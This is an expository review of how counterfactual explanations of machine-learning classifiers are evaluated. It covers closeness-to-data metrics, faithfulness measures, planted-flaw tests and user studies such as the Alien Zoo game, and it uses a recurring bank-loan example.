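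The Fréchet Inception Distance compares a whole set of counterfactuals with a set of real images. A neural network first turns each image into a list of features. With μ for the average of the features and Σ for their covariance (how much they vary, separately and together), the distance between the two sets is:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The features usually come from a network called Inception, but Hvilshøj and colleagues took 256 features from a smaller network with the same design as their classifier, because their images were too small for Inception.

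This distance ranked the methods correctly on faces. On MNIST it ranked the gradient search ahead of the generative method (50 against 91, where lower is better), although the target digit was harder to recognise in the gradient search's images. A set of barely altered digits has roughly the same averages and spread as a set of real digits. The distance also ignores which counterfactual belongs to which original, so a program that produced realistic images at random would score very well. It gives one number for the whole set, so it cannot show whether a particular explanation is good.

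Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed two scores, both based on the idea that an adversarial change usually fools one particular classifier. The *oracle score* is the percentage of counterfactuals that a second, separately trained classifier assigns to the same class as the first. If a 7 has really become a 9, the second classifier should also classify it as a 9.

The generative method had the best oracle score on all three sets of images. But some adversarial changes carry over to other classifiers, and on faces the gradient search scored only seven points lower. The score also depends heavily on the second classifier. For the same gradient-search digits, it was 73% on one pixel scale and 48% on the other.

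The *label variation score* is for data with several labels per image. For each label l, a separate classifier o predicts the label before and after the change:

LVS(l) = average over all images of JS(o(x), o(x′))

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Adding makeup to a face should produce a high score for makeup and probably for lipstick, but a low one for smiling. The generative method showed roughly this pattern. On FakeMNIST, it scored high for the new labels and zero for the digits, while the other two methods also altered the digits.

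The label variation score is more informative than a single number because it shows which other labelled attributes changed. But a person still has to decide which labels are allowed to change, and the score misses anything that has no label. For example, if a method made every face older when it added makeup, the score would not show this unless age was labelled.

A further possibility is to use the classifier's own uncertainty. Schut and colleagues average the predictions of several networks and compute the entropy of the result:

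h(x′) = −Σ p̄(y | x′) · log p̄(y | x′)

The sum runs over the classes, and p̄ is the average probability across the networks. Entropy is high if every network splits its probability between 4 and 9, which suggests an ambiguous image. It is also high if half the networks assign nearly all their probability to 4 and the other half to 9. This suggests an image unlike the training data, because training does not force the networks' predictions to match on such images.

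Schut and colleagues used low uncertainty to generate counterfactuals, but still evaluated them with IM1. They also tested the uncertainty measure itself on the breast cancer data by comparing the entropy for real test samples with the entropy for random numbers. Entropy from a single ordinary network did not separate the two, but entropy from a group of 50 networks did, after training that included adversarial examples. A bank with one ordinary classifier would therefore get little from this score, and even with 50 networks, the score would come from the same model whose explanations it was meant to evaluate.

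### Reporting several scores together

Hvilshøj and colleagues think IM1 works well enough on MNIST for comparing averages over many images, and they do not recommend abandoning it. The generative method scored best on IM1 with both pixel scales, and the differences between methods remained significant when they repeated the comparison with ten newly initialised sets of models.

IM1 is less dependable for single images. They show two counterfactuals made from the same 1, a 7 and a 0, which look about equally realistic, yet the 7 has an IM1 twice as good. They suggest that an image with more white pixels produces a larger error. But extra white pixels should affect both autoencoders, so the more likely reason may be that 7s are easier to rebuild than 0s. If IM1 is reliable only on average, a bank could use it to choose a method but not to check the explanation in a particular letter.

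They mainly advise reporting several scores, so that one can reveal where another fails. A black image may have a good IM2, but a second classifier is unlikely to classify it as an 8. Random realistic images may have a good Fréchet distance but often belong to the wrong class. For images, they recommend the Fréchet distance together with the label variation score, or with the oracle score if there is only one label.

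This makes it harder for a bad method to look good, but it doesn't settle what to conclude when the scores conflict. On MNIST, the gradient search had the best Fréchet distance and the generative method had the best oracle score. Hvilshøj and colleagues resolved the conflict by looking at the images, which would not work for 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Their experiments tested only three methods, all on images, so they don't show how the scores behave on data such as loan applications.

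Recent papers have only partly followed the advice. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons described earlier measure realism by closeness to the data, using IM1, IM2, distances or densities, so their scores may miss the same unrealistic counterfactuals.

One such blind spot is the original input. Sanchez and Tsaftaris point out that IM1 and IM2 take no account of how much a counterfactual has changed, and propose a score that does. They use an autoencoder to measure the distance d between the original and the counterfactual in compressed form. They then compute two proportions: P₁, the share of target-class examples that are no further than d from the original, and P₂, the share of original-class examples that are at least as far away as d. The score is:

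CLD = log(exp(P₁) + exp(P₂))

Lower scores are better, and the possible range is about 0.69 to 1.69. If the counterfactual has changed too much, most of the target class is nearer to the original than the counterfactual is, so P₁ is high. If it has changed too little, P₂ is high. Their own method scored 1.08, against 1.25 for the prototype search, but they had also used the score to tune their method.

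No measure of closeness to the data can detect whether a person could make the change. Mahajan and colleagues showed this with US census records, which they selected so that younger people tended to have higher incomes. They generated counterfactuals for people with low incomes using an older method that relies on an autoencoder to stay near the data. Only about 40% of these counterfactuals met the condition that nobody gets younger. For example, one changed a 41-year-old man who had not finished college into a 40-year-old with a master's degree.

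## Whether to judge an explanation against the data or the model

A counterfactual can fit the training data perfectly and still give people the wrong idea of how the model decides. Suppose a bank's model approves every application made online and refuses every one made on paper, whatever the applicant earns. In the training data, successful applicants typically earned £45,000 and applied online, and unsuccessful ones typically earned £30,000 and applied on paper, so the model learned to use the form. The bank could send a typical unsuccessful applicant either of these counterfactuals:

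| Counterfactual | Income | Form | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical successful applicant | £45,000 | Online | 0 |
| Only the form changes | £30,000 | Online | 1 |

The scores assume that the two changes are equal in size and that each autoencoder is as crude as possible, rebuilding every input as the average member of its class. Both counterfactuals are valid. The one with the worse score gives the real reason, while the one with the perfect score suggests that income matters, so a reader would wrongly expect the bank to lend to someone who earns £45,000 and applies on paper. Likewise, Van Looveren and Klaise's house with extra bedrooms is unlike most expensive houses, but it correctly shows that bedrooms alone would raise the model's valuation.

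IM1 and IM2 cannot detect the problem because they use the classifier only to determine the two classes, which in turn determine the autoencoders. If the bank switched to a model that used only income, the typical successful applicant would keep its perfect score, even though the reason for the decision would be different. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a related test from 2018, under which an explanation explains nothing about the model if it stays the same when the model's weights are randomised.

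Participants in the 2016 pilot only sorted photographs, so the pilot did not test whether they understood a model either. This suited Kim and colleagues' aim of making complex data easier to interpret.

Later studies asked people to predict a model's output, but these can also miss a false belief if the test cases come from the same data. If income and application form go together for 95% of applicants, someone who wrongly thinks the bank's model decides by income will still predict its output correctly 95% of the time. To detect this mistake, researchers would have to include unusual cases, such as high earners who apply on paper.

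### Whether the explanation helps its recipient

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, define interpretability relative to a "target model". Despite the name, this is not the model that needs explaining. It is the recipient of the explanation, which can be a person or a simple model. A procedure is δ-interpretable if:

recipient's error afterwards ≤ δ × recipient's error before

A lower δ is better, and a value above 1 means the explanation made the recipient worse. The recipient must also remain the same type, so a linear model can adjust its weights but cannot become a neural network.

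They apply the definition to an earlier study in which 47 students judged whether patients had a disease. Guessing would be right half the time. With one set of rules the students got 97% right, so δ is 3/50, or 0.06. With another they got 82% right, which gives a δ of 0.36.

The same method can have a different δ for each recipient. Dhurandhar and colleagues gave prototypes from MMD-critic, the method in the 2016 pilot, to a nearest-prototype classifier of digits. Its error rate was 23.7%, against 25.9% with random examples, so δ was 0.92. In the pilot, people's error rate was 25% with prototypes and 45% with random photographs, which would be a δ of about 0.56. The images were different and the pilot had only four participants, so this is weak evidence that people benefit more than the classifier does.

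Whether δ measures understanding of a model depends on what counts as an error. The students' answers were compared with the correct diagnoses, not with a model's output. By that standard, the bank's misleading counterfactual could do well. If high earners do repay more often, it might help a loan officer judge who will repay, while leaving the officer wrong about the model.

But under the definition, the error can also be disagreement with the explained model. In one of Dhurandhar and colleagues' examples, a simple decision tree disagreed with a more complex model 15% of the time, and a tree extracted from that model disagreed 6% of the time, for a δ of 0.4. When the recipient is a person, measuring this disagreement is a test of simulatability.

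### Whether a correct training example supports it

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) uses both the data and the model to judge a counterfactual. It calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model correctly assigns to the target class, and the model predicts that class along the whole path. An unjustified counterfactual lies on an island, a region that the model assigns to the target class but that contains no correctly classified training example of that class. Islands can arise because a classifier assigns a class to every input, including inputs in regions where it had no training data. Laugel and colleagues worry that a doctor might rely on an explanation that has no basis in existing medical cases.

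One test for islands samples many points around an input, out to the nearest correctly classified example of another class. It keeps the points that the model assigns to that class and links any that are very close together. If a chain of linked points does not reach the example, the test samples further out until the chain reaches another correctly classified example of that class or stops growing.

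They found that 29% to 81% of test inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and classifier. The highest figure was for criminal-justice records, where on average 27% of the nearby candidates were unjustified. They then ran three counterfactual methods on the inputs most at risk (at least a quarter of nearby candidates unjustified). On the criminal-justice records, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals these methods produced were justified. The lowest share, 63%, came from a dataset of only 150 flowers. Islands therefore seem to be common, but the methods usually avoided them on the more realistic data.

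Both of the bank's counterfactuals pass this test. The typical successful applicant could itself be a training example. The other connects to it because the model keeps approving online applications as income rises from £30,000 to £45,000. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples count as justified. The test can identify a decision with no support in the data, but it doesn't show which features the model relies on. An unjustified counterfactual may still be useful to an auditor, because the island is part of how the model behaves.

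### Whether it matches what the model has learned

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, measure closeness to the data separately from faithfulness to the model. They start from three counterfactuals that turn a 9 into a 7. One is almost indistinguishable from the original, one looks adversarial and one looks like a real 7. The classifier is very confident that all three are 7s, so validity cannot be used to determine which of them best represents what the classifier has learned.

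Their two definitions differ only in the distribution that the counterfactual x′ should come from:

- *Plausible*: x′ ~ p(x | y′), the real distribution of inputs in the target class y′.
- *Faithful*: x′ ~ p_θ(x | y′), the distribution that the model, with parameters θ, has learned for that class.

Plausibility in this sense is closeness to the training data of the target class. It does not depend on what anyone finds believable.

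A classifier does not normally generate inputs, so they need a way to draw samples from the second distribution. They start with a random input and repeatedly adjust it:

x_new = x − (ε²/2) ∇E(x) + ε · noise

E is the energy, the negative of the model's raw score for the target class. Each step therefore moves the input, with some randomness, towards a higher score. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from the resulting samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real training examples of the target class.

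They also propose a search method, ECCCo, which penalises high energy and uncertain predictions. They compare it with Wachter and colleagues' method and with REVISE, which stays close to the data by searching the compressed space of an autoencoder. These are the results on Californian housing data (lower is better):

| Model explained | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
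| Group of ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Group of joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, the two standards conflict. ECCCo's counterfactuals are the most faithful, but they are more than three times as far from the real data as REVISE's. For joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them, the two methods score almost the same on faithfulness and are fairly close on plausibility. Closeness to the data may therefore be a reasonable guide to faithfulness when a model has learned the data well, but someone has to check that it has.

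The evidence for ECCCo is weaker than its ranking suggests. On the ordinary networks, its unfaithfulness is only 9% lower than that of Wachter and colleagues' method, and on handwritten digits the gap is under 2%. The comparison is also partly circular, because ECCCo searches for low-energy inputs and the metric compares them with samples chosen in much the same way. The metric also requires the model's gradients, so it cannot assess decision trees.

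Measuring closeness to samples drawn from the model would not settle the bank's case either. Income has no effect on the model's score, so the samples would be online applications with random incomes, and both counterfactuals would be about equally close to them. The metric would no longer penalise the counterfactual that changes only the form, but showing that the other contains an unnecessary change would require a measure of sparsity.

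Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, adopt the same definition of faithfulness and object to methods that rely on outside image generators, because these can ignore the classifier's decision boundary. They move an image's features across that boundary inside the classifier, then train another network to turn the new features into a picture. Their method therefore still depends partly on a second model. When they trained that network simply to keep the picture close to the original, it added imperceptible noise that changed the classifier's decision.

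### Planting a flaw to see whether explanations reveal it

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by giving a model a known flaw. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it tended to appear with one expression. A classifier trained on these pictures can use the tag to decide whether someone is smiling. If it does, a revealing counterfactual would change the tag and leave the mouth alone. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-quality picture that clearly shows which features the model uses is worth more than a realistic one that does not.

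One of their measures is the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the output of a second model, trained to imitate the first. Hvilshøj and colleagues' oracle score instead uses a classifier trained separately on the data. In the bank example, the counterfactual that changes only the form would change the output of the bank's model and of a good imitator, but not that of a separate classifier, which might rely on income.

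They also measure whether the explanations help to repair the model. A simulated user, who knows the correct labels, uses the counterfactuals to add corrected training examples. After retraining, they compute:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

They measure accuracy on data in which the tag no longer correlates with the expression. Retraining with their method removed 70% of one classifier's errors, compared with 3% to 38% for three older methods. This is good evidence that the counterfactuals contained information about the flaw, though real users might not notice it.

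Staying close to the data also helped. On artificial images of squares, removing the part of the method that keeps counterfactuals realistic reduced the share of counterfactuals that also changed the imitator's output from 96% to 41%, and the gain from 93% to 33%. Staying close to the data rules out many adversarial changes, so it can make an explanation more faithful as well as more realistic. But it doesn't rule out all of them. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) also warns, for counterfactuals about graphs, that a realistic change can still exploit a local quirk of the model.

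In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) used a newer method to find a flaw that nobody had planted in a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. They changed one visual feature at a time and counted an edit only if it changed the real classifier's decision and a check confirmed that the intended feature had changed. Forty such edits involved a view along the rail tracks. Retraining with corrected examples raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. The repair still depended on human judgment, because the first author decided which features were irrelevant.

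They trust gain more than agreement with an imitator, because a meaningless change can sometimes alter both models' outputs. In their tests on hair colour, 95% of one older method's successful counterfactuals also changed the imitator's output, but the average gain was only 5%.

These tests have not become standard. Furman and colleagues' 2026 benchmark includes validity, proximity, sparsity and closeness to the data, but not faithfulness. *CONFEX* (2025) likewise treats a counterfactual as a "realistic and interpretable alternative" if it is close to the data.

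### When a realistic alternative matters more

Someone who wants a loan next year has good reason to prefer realism. "Apply online" accurately describes the bank's model but may be poor advice, because the bank could correct the flaw before the applicant tries again, or could lend money that the applicant cannot repay. An income of £45,000 would be more likely to satisfy a corrected model too. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) argue that applicants who follow the advice should end up with credit profiles like those of people who have repaid their loans. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) similarly measures feasibility by the distance to nearby training examples.

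This is a strong argument for requiring realism in advice, but not for ignoring the model. An applicant who raised their income to £45,000 and applied on paper again would still be refused. The advice also has to tell them not to apply on paper again, which requires knowing what the model uses.

Limiting explanations to achievable changes can also conceal discrimination. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) cites Barocas and colleagues' warning that emphasising the features easiest to change may hide a decision's reliance on characteristics that people cannot change. If a bank would have approved the same application from a younger person, the applicant cannot change their age but may want to use that fact in a complaint.

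*Counterfactual Training* tries to reduce the conflict by changing the model. During training, Altmeyer and colleagues generate faithful counterfactuals and penalise the model when these differ from real examples of the target class. They can exempt features such as age from this penalty, which makes the model rely more on features that people can change. The resulting counterfactuals were about 10% closer to the data on three of four real tabular datasets, with no significant change on the fourth. The method does not reliably make a better decision easier to reach. With age held fixed, the required change shrank by 66% on one credit dataset but grew by 18% on another.

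The right standard therefore depends on what the explanation is for. Auditors, developers and people contesting a decision need faithfulness to the model first, even when the counterfactual describes an unlikely or impossible person. People seeking a different decision need a counterfactual that is valid, realistic and achievable for them, and it should identify every change the model requires. Closeness to the data is enough only when the purpose is to learn about the data, as it was in the 2016 pilot.

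## Whether better scores improve people's performance

Explanations that are closer to the training data or more faithful help a loan applicant only if they lead the applicant to predict or choose better. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) ran the most direct test of this for counterfactuals in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. People learned more from counterfactuals closest to the original input than from ones taken from the training data, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

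### Feeding imaginary aliens

Participants played zookeepers who had to work out what a species of alien should eat. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves of each of five plants. Good combinations made the pack of aliens grow and bad ones made it shrink. After every second round, the game showed participants their last two choices, each with a counterfactual, which was a combination that would have given a better result. They had to stay on that screen for at least ten seconds. The ten best players earned a bonus.

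A decision tree, at most four decisions deep, determined how the pack grew. Kuhl and colleagues trained it on artificial data in which growth depended on only three plants. More leaves of plant 2 led to more growth, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

One group received the closest counterfactuals, found by a search like Wachter and colleagues'. For the second group, the search could return only combinations that appeared in the training data. Kuhl and colleagues thought that seeing training examples repeatedly would give people a more accurate picture of the data. They predicted that the second group would grow larger packs, decide faster, name the relevant plants more accurately and find the explanations more useful.

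The study recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 26 under rules set in advance, mostly for repetitive answers or failed attention checks. That left 40 people in the closest group and 34 in the training-example group.

The groups' pack sizes did not differ significantly in the first ten rounds. The closest group had larger packs in round 11 (Cohen's d = 0.69, p = 0.012) and round 12 (d = 1.10, p < 0.001). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 is large. Across the whole game, the difference between the two learning curves was significant but small (partial η² = 0.03, p = 0.017), and Kuhl and colleagues say larger studies need to confirm this difference.

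None of the other measures separated the groups. Both made decisions faster as the game went on, especially after the first round, and neither was significantly faster than the other. The survey afterwards gave these averages:

| Survey measure | Closest | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant plants, correct out of 5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Irrelevant plants, correct out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Feedback was helpful, 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
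| Could make use of the feedback, 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Feedback would help others, 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The closest group had grown the larger packs, but it was not significantly better at naming the relevant plants than guessing, which would get 2.5 plants right.

The way the game counted aliens may have exaggerated the late differences. Each round, the game multiplied a player's pack by the tree's output, a number between 0 and 2, so someone who found an ideal diet halfway through could finish with up to 64 times as many aliens as they had at that point. A few such people could account for much of a group's average. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) gives this problem as the reason for changing the rule in the next version of the game, where a pack gained or lost at most ten aliens per round. The data from the comparison are public, so someone could check whether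 the typical player in the closest group also did better.

### Plausible to a person

Kuhl and colleagues explain their result by separating closeness to the training data from perceived plausibility, which is how believable a person finds a counterfactual. Participants have no experience of feeding aliens, so a typical diet looks no more familiar to them than an unusual one. They can, however, see how far the suggestion is from their own choice. If small changes seem more plausible than large ones, participants may have found the closest counterfactuals the more plausible of the two kinds.

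Psychologists have some evidence for this link. In seven studies with 6,405 people, De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021) found that people judged an imagined alternative more plausible when the world it described seemed more similar to the real one (*Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*). This roughly fits David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, although Lewis was writing about when such statements are true, not what people find believable.

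But similarity may not be all that matters. *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (2023) describes an experiment about the diet of another fictional animal. Participants learned, for example, that the animal had eaten one berry that day, and said how much it could plausibly have eaten instead. The results suggest that people imagine small changes to the causes of what happened, even when they have to infer those causes. A numerically close alternative could therefore still seem far-fetched if no small change to the causes would have produced it. A loan applicant knows what it would take to earn another £15,000, but a player of the alien game doesn't know why one plant is better than another and may have only similarity to judge by.

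Kuhl and colleagues also never asked participants how plausible they found the counterfactuals, so the explanation is a conjecture. They offer two others: a near miss may motivate people to try harder, and larger changes may take more mental effort to process. The effort explanation need not involve plausibility. Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026), in *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty*, report that difficulty imagining an alternative to a past event does not make it seem less plausible.

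In an exploratory survey for *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, people preferred counterfactuals far from the original because these seemed to offer a detailed plan of action. Preferring a counterfactual is different from finding it plausible, but this result is a reason to doubt that people will always prefer the smallest change.

A simpler explanation is that the training examples contained distracting changes. Suppose someone feeds the aliens three leaves of plant 2 and one of plant 4. The closest counterfactual might only add a leaf of plant 2. If that combination is missing from the training data, the group shown training examples might see one that also has fewer leaves of plant 1, even though plant 1 has no effect, and participants could not tell which change mattered.

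This would explain the larger packs, but then the closest group should also have been better at naming the relevant plants, and it was not. The survey question may have been too crude to detect the difference. In the later study, Kuhl and colleagues found no difference between two groups' average scores on this question, although everyone in one group and only 57% of the other had recognised the most important plant.

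### What closeness to the data meant in the game

The result is a good reason not to assume that counterfactuals from the training data are easier to learn from. But it is weaker evidence about IM1 and IM2 than it may seem, because of how Kuhl and colleagues made the data. They listed every possible combination of plants 100 times with its growth rate, 3,276,800 entries in all, and sampled 10,922 of them to train the tree. The sample had to leave out some combinations, because otherwise every closest counterfactual would also have been a training example.

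The full list contains 32,768 combinations, so at least two-thirds of them were missing from the training data. If the sampling was random, they were missing by chance. In real data, combinations are usually missing for a reason. For example, few houses have six bedrooms and very little floor area. In the alien data, the plants varied independently of one another, so there was no such pattern to learn. A combination in the training data was no more typical of good diets than a missing one that produced the same growth.

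Kuhl and colleagues did not compute IM1 or IM2 either. Both scores need a target class, and IM1 also needs an original class, but the tree predicted a growth rate. The experiment compared counterfactuals taken from the training set with counterfactuals that made the smallest possible change. Even if the growth rates had been divided into classes, both kinds might have scored much the same, since both could fit the target class equally well. The experiment also didn't hold the size of the change constant while varying how well the counterfactual fitted the data.

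The game also lacked the problem that closeness to the data is supposed to solve. It used five plants and whole numbers of leaves, so every change in a counterfactual was visible and easy to describe, unlike the scattered dots that can change a classifier's label for an image from 0 to 5. And because the tree determined how the aliens grew, the training data could not reveal any truth about their diet beyond the tree's own rules.

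Prior knowledge might also change the result. A doctor knows which measurements usually rise together and may find a typical example much easier to interpret than a slightly altered one. Kuhl and colleagues used aliens in their study so that no participant would have such knowledge, and they limit their conclusions to novices exploring an unfamiliar system.

### Counterfactuals against no explanation

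*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* reports two experiments that tested whether counterfactuals help at all. They took place in March 2022, about four months after the other data were collected. In each experiment, one group received counterfactuals and the other saw only a summary of its past choices. Three plants affected growth in one experiment and two in the other.

| | Three plants matter | Two plants matter |
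|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 39 | 43 |
| Rounds in which the counterfactual group was significantly ahead | 9 to 12 | 5 to 12 |
| Relevant plants, correct out of 5: counterfactuals / none | 3.0 / 1.9 | 3.2 / 3.0 |
| Feedback was helpful, 1 to 5: counterfactuals / none | 3.7 / 1.8 | 4.7 / 3.7 |

The benefit was large in each of those rounds (d ≥ 1.47). In the harder experiment, everyone who received no counterfactuals finished with two aliens, the fewest the game allowed. Decision times again fell, with no significant difference between the groups. The ratings did differ this time, so the survey could detect a large difference in experience, but it might have missed a small one between two kinds of counterfactual.

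A participant could grow a large pack without fully understanding the model, because each counterfactual showed a better meal that they could remember and copy in the next round. Warren and colleagues' experiment on the alcohol limit, in which people had to predict new cases without explanations, was a stricter test and found a much smaller benefit. Being able to follow the advice may still be enough for someone who wants a loan.

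A third study replicated the benefit with more people and a bonus for the best players. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, recruited 161 participants and analysed the game results of 158. One group saw a choice that would have been better, another saw one that would have been worse, a third saw one of each, and a fourth saw no counterfactuals. By round 8, people who saw only better choices had grown significantly larger packs than every other group. People who saw only worse choices did not do significantly better than those who saw no counterfactuals. Ratings of the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups.

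The same search produced both the better and the worse alternatives by looking for the smallest change. A proximity score would therefore not show which kind was more useful, and neither would a score for closeness to the data. Usefulness depended on whether the counterfactual pointed towards the participant's goal.

### Correctness in known steps

Researchers have tested the link between scores and performance more thoroughly for explanations that highlight parts of an input than for counterfactual explanations. In the best-controlled of these experiments, reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how accurately the highlighting showed what a simulated AI had used, while making sure the highlighting looked the same.

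Baer and colleagues showed each of 200 participants a series of wiggly lines and asked them to predict whether the AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers had added a peak to every class A line and a valley to every class B line, 30 points wide on a line of 200. The rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so the added part was hard to find without help. A heatmap showed participants where to look, and it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley, depending on the group. The less accurate heatmaps were shifted to one side.

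Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. They had the heatmap throughout. It showed where the peak or valley was but not which it was, so it did not reveal the answer. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Predictions correct (SD) | People who named the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% (23.7) | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% (17.9) | 17 of 51 |
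| 70% | 54.4% (13.1) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% (12.5) | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and at 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of ten points or more.

They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. A steady decline that stops at the level of guessing would fit the figures about as well. Accuracy fell by about 7 points in the first step and 8 in the second. Another fall of that size would have taken it to about 47%, but people who have learned nothing still get about 50% by guessing.

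Even when the heatmaps were 100% correct, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed near 50%, which is close to guessing. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the pattern the AI used. Nine described a wrong one and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the pattern, or the pattern may just be hard to put into words.

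Participants were poor judges of how well they understood the AI. When the heatmap was 70% correct, 40% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the heatmap was fully correct, and even then the relationship was weak to moderate.

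This is strong evidence that large differences in correctness can affect performance when nothing else varies. But every group had a heatmap, so we can't tell whether the inaccurate ones misled people or just failed to help. The simulated AI also always classified the lines correctly, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the data. The experiment therefore could not separate these two standards, which conflict in the example of the bank that approves only online applications.

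Baer and colleagues note that correctness would mean something different for counterfactuals, which they list as future work. A counterfactual is correct in a basic sense if it changes the model's output, even if it is unrealistic.

### Faithfulness scores on real methods

With real explanation methods, the connection between scores and performance has been harder to find. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of 723. They tested six methods that highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. Participants studied images with the classifier's predictions and the highlighting, then predicted its output for new images without any highlighting. A method's usefulness was:

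utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A value above 1 means the explanations helped. Participants had three training rounds of five images each, and Colin and colleagues combined the results of all three.

The study used three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow. The best method, Grad-CAM, had a utility of 1.34, and after the last round people who had trained with it predicted 84% of the classifier's outputs correctly, against 63% without explanations. In the second, the classifier distinguished two families of leaves, and the best methods reached a utility of 1.13. The third used images of red foxes and kit foxes, half of them misclassified, and no method had a significant benefit.

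Colin and colleagues then compared utility with a common faithfulness score, which measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the pixels that an explanation marks as most important are removed. Methods with better scores were no more useful to people and, if anything, were slightly less useful. Some of the least useful methods in the first two tasks had some of the best scores.

This does not contradict Baer and colleagues. The six methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness, and either of those other differences could have hidden an effect of faithfulness. Removing pixels may also be a poor way to measure faithfulness. Colin and colleagues could not have separated these possibilities with only six methods per task. But their comparison is closer to what a developer does when choosing a method by its score, and the score did not help in that situation.

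The visual similarity of the highlighted parts of the two classes was a better predictor of how much the highlighting helped people. The highlighting helped less when those parts looked alike. Colin and colleagues suggest that highlighting shows people where to look but not what to look for. Knowing that a classifier uses a fox's ears doesn't much help someone who can't tell which ear shape it associates with which kind of fox. A counterfactual could in principle show this by presenting the same fox with different ears.

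### A small change that misled people

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested counterfactual images in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, with slightly different leg positions. They arranged the training images so that colour and block shape were also related to the class, while background and posture were not. A neural network learned to tell the animals apart, mainly by their legs.

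Participants judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw counterfactuals, shown as rows of images in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other. A second group saw a plain grid of 50 images sorted by the network's prediction and its certainty. The third saw groups of images with highlighted regions, which an automatic method had identified as concepts the network used. Of the 240 people who completed the study, Sixt and colleagues analysed the answers of 192.

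| Correct answers | Counterfactuals | Image grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |
| Legs | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Shape of blocks | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorting the images (p = 0.44). They helped people notice the legs and the colour but made them worse at recognising that the background was irrelevant. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons of single attributes, but all three differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

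The counterfactuals had slightly altered the background. Sixt and colleagues confirmed this by training a separate network to measure each attribute. On average, the background changed by 0.045 along a row, compared with 0.44 for colour and 0.66 for the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the change, 12 concluded that the background mattered.

Measures of closeness to the data would probably miss this fault. Both animals appeared on every colour of background, so a Stretchy still resembles other Stretchies just as closely after a slight shift in colour. Such a small change would also barely affect proximity. Hvilshøj and colleagues' label variation score might detect it, because it measures each labelled attribute separately, much as Sixt and colleagues' extra network did.

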